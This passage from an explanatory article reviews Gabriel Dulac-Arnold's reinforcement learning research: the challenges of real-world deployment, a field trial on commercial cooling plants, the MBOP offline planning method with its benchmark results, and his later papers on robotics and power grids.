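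In the easy setting, actions and observations are each delayed by three steps, rewards are delayed by ten, and sensors occasionally fail for a single step. At this level, each difficulty alone left performance close to the best, but together they lowered D4PG's score by nearly half on two tasks and by almost 90% on the humanoid. DMPO did even worse on the humanoid, where its score fell from 788 to about 1.

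This is the study's most useful result, because real systems rarely have only one problem at a time. However, part of the drop may occur simply because the delays add up. A three-step delay in observing and a three-step delay in acting put six steps between an event and the response to it, and neither algorithm was designed to handle that. The combined tests also leave out safety constraints and competing goals, two of the challenges that matter most in an industrial plant.

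Dulac-Arnold and colleagues released the code as realworldrl-suite. It adds adjustable difficulties to eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems, so that other researchers can test their algorithms under the same conditions.

### Weaknesses of the list

The 2019 paper acknowledges that Hester and his doctoral supervisor, Peter Stone, had already named four of the nine challenges in their 2013 work on robots: limited data, large state and action spaces, delays and real-time response. The other five mostly concern taking over an existing system from its owners, which involves learning from its logs, respecting its limits, dealing with its unclear goals and explaining the policy to the people in charge.

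Explainability remains the least developed of these challenges. User studies can show whether people understand a policy, but the papers offer no standard task or score for comparing methods.

A more serious weakness is that the "real-world" benchmark is itself a simulator, so doing well on it shows only that a program can cope with the faults the benchmark's designers thought to include. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. It draws on the list to analyse a controller for the heating system of a research factory in Darmstadt. The controller had trained in a carefully calibrated simulator, whose totals for electricity and gas over two days were within about 6% of the measured ones.

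In 90 simulated days, the learned controller had operating costs of 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.8 for the existing rules. In a three-day run on the real system, its costs were 8.6 cents, compared with 8.3 for the rules, and it fell short of the target water temperature by 3.5°C, compared with 1.1°C. The simulated advantage did not carry over to the real run, though three days is too short to settle which controller is cheaper, particularly as the two runs began from different conditions.

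Garau-Luis, Crawley and Cameron (2021), in *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world*, expand the list to 18 entries by splitting some of the original items and adding new ones, such as coordinating several agents and keeping a policy stable after deployment. They drop real-time response as a separate entry because researchers rarely study it in isolation, and they treat explainability as a wider social issue outside their scope.

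Garau-Luis and colleagues' comparison of general and field-specific research is more useful than the longer list. General research produces methods that could apply widely, but it usually stops at simulations and doesn't cover what happens after deployment. Researchers in a particular field start from a real problem but often tailor a program to a few scenarios, while an operator needs one that handles every situation that will arise in service. If no single program can, Garau-Luis and colleagues suggest using several, or leaving some situations to other methods.

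Their success stories also suggest that choosing a problem with fewer of the nine difficulties helps. Google's Loon project used reinforcement learning to steer high-altitude balloons, whose movements do not change the wind. Facebook, which had data from millions of users, used it to decide when to send notifications.

### A trial on real cooling plants

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, with Mankowitz as last author, is a better test of the list because it deals with working equipment. The savings were 9% at a university and 13% at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. At each site, the learned controller and the existing rules ran on alternate days for three months. The analysis compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

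That design makes the savings fairly convincing for the period of the trials. Savings over a whole year could be lower, because the controller saved more in cool weather and at low loads, and the trials ran as the seasons were changing. But engineers had tuned the existing rules beforehand, so savings compared with an ordinary plant might be higher.

The trial confirmed several items on the list and made some of them look harder. The plant produced only about 300 records a day. There were roughly ten times as many records from the old rules, but those rules had used the same settings so consistently that the neural networks learned to ignore the actions. The engineers found this by changing one setting, such as the number of chillers running, and checking whether the predictions changed sensibly. They ended up training the system only on data from periods when it was in control, so a large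 log does not guarantee passing the first check.

The controller had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. Facility managers could easily recognise a bad situation but had never needed to write down every constraint in advance. Some of the resulting constraints conflicted and left no permitted action. Others were so tight that the old rule-based control also broke them, so the team had to relax them.

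The system fell back to the old rules if a violation exceeded a set tolerance or if no permitted action remained, and a person had to switch the learned controller back on. But like the data-centre system, it also discarded actions likely to break a limit, which is in line with the 2019 advice.

Two of the trial's problems were not listed as separate challenges. The plant had separate operating modes for warm and cold weather, and some actions took effect within minutes while others mattered for hours. Chillers, for example, could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so the engineers wrote separate rules for how many to run. The trial was too short to test the fixes one by one, so it is unclear which produced the savings.

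*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the trial as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that the controller was more than predictive control. The distinction is slight, because the commercial system used an algorithm similar to the one in the data centres and mostly chose the action with the lowest predicted energy use over the next 15 minutes, with a penalty for uncertainty.

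### Learning after deployment

Researchers still use the list. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Optimization in Automation* (2025) cites it when discussing deployment, and Lademann and colleagues mention a 2025 workshop paper by Matthew Schlegel and others that applies the list to power grids.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) puts more emphasis on what happens once a system is running. It names two central difficulties: too little exploration data, which is on the original list, and the need to redesign and redeploy a system as its surroundings change. The 2020 follow-up had suggested adding a related challenge, handling systems that gain new sensors or actions over time.

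Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, cite the 2019 paper on the need for retraining but go further, arguing that a deployed program should never stop learning if it still receives a reward signal and its surroundings are too complex to master in advance. They identify four kinds of change after deployment: those the program causes itself, those with outside causes, changes in its goals, and situations it has never met. The 2019 paper mentions policies that adapt, but its main measure for changing conditions is average performance across a set of altered systems, on which a fixed policy can score well.

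The cooling trial supports their case to some extent, because its networks retrained every day on the latest data. So does a system that the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed in 2021, which kept learning how to match drivers with passengers. Behdin and colleagues report that it increased revenue by more than $30 million a year. But every update produces a new policy, and earlier safety checks may not hold for it. Lyft's engineers found it hard to trust an algorithm that could update itself, and ran extensive experiments before using it everywhere.

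## Later work at Google: planning from logged data, robots and Gemini

The first of the nine checks is whether a program can learn a usable policy from the existing controller's logs. Dulac-Arnold's main attempt to pass it is a method he developed with Arthur Argenson, a colleague at Google. *Model-Based Offline Planning* (Argenson and Dulac-Arnold, 2020) describes MBOP, a controller that learns only from logs and then plans each action while the system is running. The two researchers presented it in 2021 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

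Most offline methods of the time produced a fixed policy, which responds quickly but has to be retrained for a new goal. MBOP instead uses a model of the system to compare possible plans at every step, so an operator can change the goal or add a limit without retraining.

### How the planner works

MBOP trains three kinds of neural network on the logs:

- A model of the system takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward.
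- An imitation of the behaviour policy takes the state and the previous action and predicts what the old controller would do next.
- A return estimate predicts the total reward over a fixed number of later steps.

MBOP trains its return estimate on reward totals from the logs, so it never needs a value for an action missing from them. Ordinary Q-learning does need such values, which is why it switched the heater off in a cold room. MBOP normally trains three networks of each kind from different random starting weights and averages their predictions, which makes planning more stable.

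At every time step, the planner goes through the same procedure:

1. It simulates a batch of candidate plans from the current state, usually 100. At each step of a plan, an imitation network proposes an action and the planner adds random noise to it. In some tasks it also blends in 20% of the matching action from its previous plan, so that it doesn't start from scratch each time. The model then predicts the next state.
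2. It adds up the predicted rewards along each plan and adds the return estimate for the point where the plan ends. A plan only four steps long can therefore still take later effects into account.
3. It averages the candidate plans, giving more weight to those with higher predicted returns.
4. It carries out the first action of the averaged plan, observes the new state and starts again.

The action at step t of the averaged plan is

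Σₙ exp(κRₙ) aₙ,ₜ / Σₙ exp(κRₙ),

where Rₙ is the predicted return of plan n, aₙ,ₜ is its action at step t, and κ sets how strongly the average favours the better plans. Suppose three plans have predicted returns of 10, 9 and 5, and their first actions are 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4. With κ = 0 the planner takes the plain average, 0.13. With κ = 1 it takes 0.49, and with κ = 5 it takes 0.60, almost exactly the best plan's action.

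The imitation networks keep the candidate plans close to the logged behaviour, where the model has data to learn from. Without this limit, the planner would tend to find plans that look excellent only because the model's predictions about them are wrong. The drawback is that MBOP is unlikely to find good actions that the old controller never tried. In the one-room heater example, the imitation networks always propose "off" in a warm room. Noise might produce a plan that runs the heater there, but the model's prediction would be unreliable because the log contains no such case.

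### Adding a goal or a limit

To add an objective, the operator supplies a function that scores each predicted state. The planner totals these scores along each plan to get a second return, R′ₙ, and changes the weight of the plan to

exp(κRₙ + κ′R′ₙ),

where κ′ sets the importance of the new objective. Setting κ to zero makes the weights ignore the original reward.

For example, suppose plan A has a predicted return of 10 and plan B has one of 8. With κ = 1, A gets about 7.4 times B's weight. Now suppose the operator adds a penalty of 1 for every step a cart spends on the wrong half of its track, with κ′ = 1. If A spends four steps there and B none, their totals become 6 and 8, and B gets about 7.4 times A's weight.

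Argenson and Dulac-Arnold tried this on three simulated systems. A cart balancing a pole stayed on one half of its track and still scored above 750 out of 1,000. When required to keep its body low, a two-legged walker did so nearly 80% of the time and scored 730. A four-legged robot could be steered in new directions, but the imitation and the return estimate still biased it towards moving forwards, because both had been trained on logs of a robot walking forwards.

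The walker's result shows that these limits are preferences, because MBOP gives less weight to a plan that breaks one but doesn't rule it out. A plant owner who sets a limit on water temperature would not accept 80%. The data-centre and commercial cooling systems were stricter and discarded any action they predicted would break a limit. MBOP also cannot detect changes in the system it controls, such as wear.

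### What 50 seconds of data can do

The test data came from two public collections. Gülçehre, Wang and colleagues assembled one of them, *RL Unplugged* (2020), so that researchers could compare offline methods on the same logs under the same rules. Dulac-Arnold was the eleventh of its 18 authors. It covers Atari games and simulated motor control, including tasks from realworldrl-suite. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) argues that such collections are too small and artificial to capture the difficulties of real logs, and instead offers over a million StarCraft II games, most of them played by amateurs.

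For MBOP, the RL Unplugged logs came from a controller at about 70% of full performance. The scores below are out of 1,000.

| Task | Logged steps | Imitation alone | MBOP | MBOP without imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole | 5,000 | 229 | 803 | 606 |
| Cart-pole | 500,000 | 612 | 846 | 841 |
| Four-legged robot | 5,000 | 796 | 974 | 562 |
| Four-legged robot | 500,000 | 973 | 995 | 994 |
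| Walker | 10,000 | 245 | 251 | 46 |
| Walker | 50,000 | 616 | 775 | 87 |
| Walker | 5,000,000 | 760 | 909 | 784 |

On cart-pole, MBOP came close to its best score with 5,000 steps of data, which is five attempts lasting about 50 seconds in total. On the walker, which falls over easily, it needed about ten minutes of data to find a reasonable policy. The last column shows that the imitation matters a lot when data are scarce. With plenty of data, the planner performs almost as well without it on the two easier tasks.

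The 50-second figure counts only the training data. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold also searched for the best planner settings for each dataset, apparently by running the planner on the simulated system, which an engineer with only logs could not do. This is less serious because the scores held up over a wide range of settings, but they left the problem of choosing settings from logs alone to later work.

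Filtering the logs could matter more than the paper suggests. On the walker and the four-legged robot, Argenson and Dulac-Arnold dropped the worst episodes before training the imitation policy and the return estimate, and they describe the benefit as slight. Their appendix reports a much larger effect in some cases. With 25,000 steps from the four-legged robot, MBOP scored 973 using the best tenth of the episodes and 115 using all of them. With 5,000 steps, filtering made almost no difference.

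### Where it did poorly

The second collection, D4RL, allowed a comparison with MBPO and MOPO, two methods that use a learned model to train a fixed policy. MOPO, the later of the two, adds a penalty when the policy goes where the model is uncertain. A D4RL score of 100 is roughly the level of a fully trained policy. "Medium" logs come from a half-trained controller, and "medium-expert" logs add data from an expert.

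| Logs | Simulated robot | Imitation alone | MBOP | MOPO | MBPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | Half-cheetah | 35.0 | 44.6 | 40.2 | 28.3 |
| Medium | Hopper | 48.1 | 48.8 | 26.5 | 4.9 |
| Medium | Walker | 15.4 | 41.0 | 14.0 | 12.7 |
| Medium-expert | Half-cheetah | 90.8 | 105.9 | 57.9 | 9.7 |
| Medium-expert | Hopper | 15.0 | 55.1 | 51.7 | 56.0 |
| Medium-expert | Walker | 65.5 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 7.6 |
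| Random | Half-cheetah | 0.0 | 6.3 | 31.9 | 30.7 |
| Random | Hopper | 9.0 | 10.8 | 13.3 | 4.5 |
| Random | Walker | 0.1 | 8.1 | 13.0 | 8.6 |

MBOP beat MOPO on all six datasets from reasonably competent controllers, though its scores varied too much for some of the margins to be meaningful. On the medium-expert hopper logs, its scores had a standard deviation of 44 across runs. MBOP lost to MOPO on all three random datasets. On the "mixed" logs, which record a controller's whole training history, it scored 42, 12 and 10 on the three robots, while MBPO scored 47, 50 and 22.

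Argenson and Dulac-Arnold blame the reliance on imitation. If the old controller acted at random, its actions aren't worth imitating. If the logs mix several ways of doing a task, the imitation networks tend to output something in between, because they learn by minimising squared error. For example, if a vehicle steered left around an obstacle in half the logs and right in the other half, the average would take it straight into the obstacle.

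At the other extreme, planning adds little when the old controller is already excellent. When a simulated hand had to open a door and the logs came from an expert, imitation alone did about as well as MBOP and slightly better on the largest datasets. MBOP is best suited to improving a consistent but mediocre controller, which many industrial plants have. All of these results come from simulation, and the paper lists tests on real robots as upcoming work.

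### Offline learning since then

By 2023, methods without planning scored much higher than MBOP on mixed logs. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports 96 on the hopper and 85 on the walker for a version of conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the logs. MBOP had scored 12 and 10, but the comparison is rough because the datasets had changed. Plain imitation scored under 10 on the old hopper logs and 45 on the newer ones.

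More recently, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that staying close to the logs makes sense for a policy that will never change after deployment, but not for one that can still learn. If training nearly rules out an unfamiliar action, the policy may never try it and find out that it was good. They want offline training to produce policies that remember what has happened since deployment, keep some chance of trying untested actions and correct their own mistakes.

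One way to do this is to keep several models that all fit the logs but make different predictions about situations the logs don't cover. The thermostat's logs fit a model in which heating a warm room keeps it warm equally as well as one in which the room goes cold anyway. Running the heater for one hour in a warm room shows which model is right, at a penalty of 1. The test is well worth this penalty because, if the room stays warm, the policy can avoid the larger penalty for a cold room in every later hour.

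Ni and colleagues class MBOP as a method that improves decisions after training, but note that such methods usually consider only plans within the range of the logged data. Their own proposal has less evidence so far. Earlier demonstrations were mostly on very simple problems or slightly modified tasks, and relaxing the caution brings back the inflated value estimates it was meant to prevent. They suggest that planning over long horizons can limit this inflation, but accept that some caution may still be necessary, as it certainly would be in a cooling plant, where an experiment can cost far more than an hour of heating.

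### Power grids, labels and robots

Dulac-Arnold's other papers from these years cover a wide range of problems, and he was one of several authors on most of them. He was joint first author of the earliest, *Deep multi-class learning from label proportions* (Dulac-Arnold, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2019), which trained image classifiers on groups of images when only the share of each category in a group was known. This could help where a doctor can estimate the proportion of cancer cells but has no time to label each one. Accuracy hardly fell for groups of up to about 16 images but was close to chance for groups of a thousand.

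He was the third of ten authors on *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), which describes a competition to run a simulated power grid without blackouts. The competition attracted over 300 participants. A reinforcement learning team from the Chinese company Baidu won both tracks, but on one of them a simple rule-based program that tested its actions in simulation finished less than two points behind.

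The robot papers address the shortage of data and the lack of shared benchmarks. *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans* (Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, 2022) uses videos of people handling objects to estimate how far a robot is from finishing a task, and turns that estimate into a reward. Simulated robot arms trained with this reward learned up to 18 times faster than those rewarded only for success.

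*Barkour* (Caluwaerts, Iscen and colleagues, 2023), which he wrote with 43 co-authors, presents an obstacle course for four-legged robots, modelled on dog agility competitions. The team's robot completed the course at half the speed of a dog.

Dulac-Arnold was eighth of 21 authors on *RoboVQA* (Sermanet, Ding and colleagues, 2023), which collected videos of robots and people doing everyday jobs in three office buildings, with questions and answers about each. A small model trained on this data needed human correction on 44% of its planning steps, compared with 81% for a much larger model not trained on it. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025).

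### His present post

Google DeepMind was formed by a merger in April 2023. The Barkour paper, published the following month, and RoboVQA, published in November, both list Google DeepMind as Dulac-Arnold's affiliation. A copy of his Bluesky profile describes him as working there on "Gemini Thinking". Gemini is Google's family of large AI models, and "Gemini Thinking" presumably refers to versions that reason at length before they answer.

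The Gemini role remains unconfirmed. His undated Google Research page still describes his earlier post at Brain. His dblp entry, last updated in November 2025, lists no Gemini report, and its newest items are 2024 conference papers on Barkour and RoboVQA.
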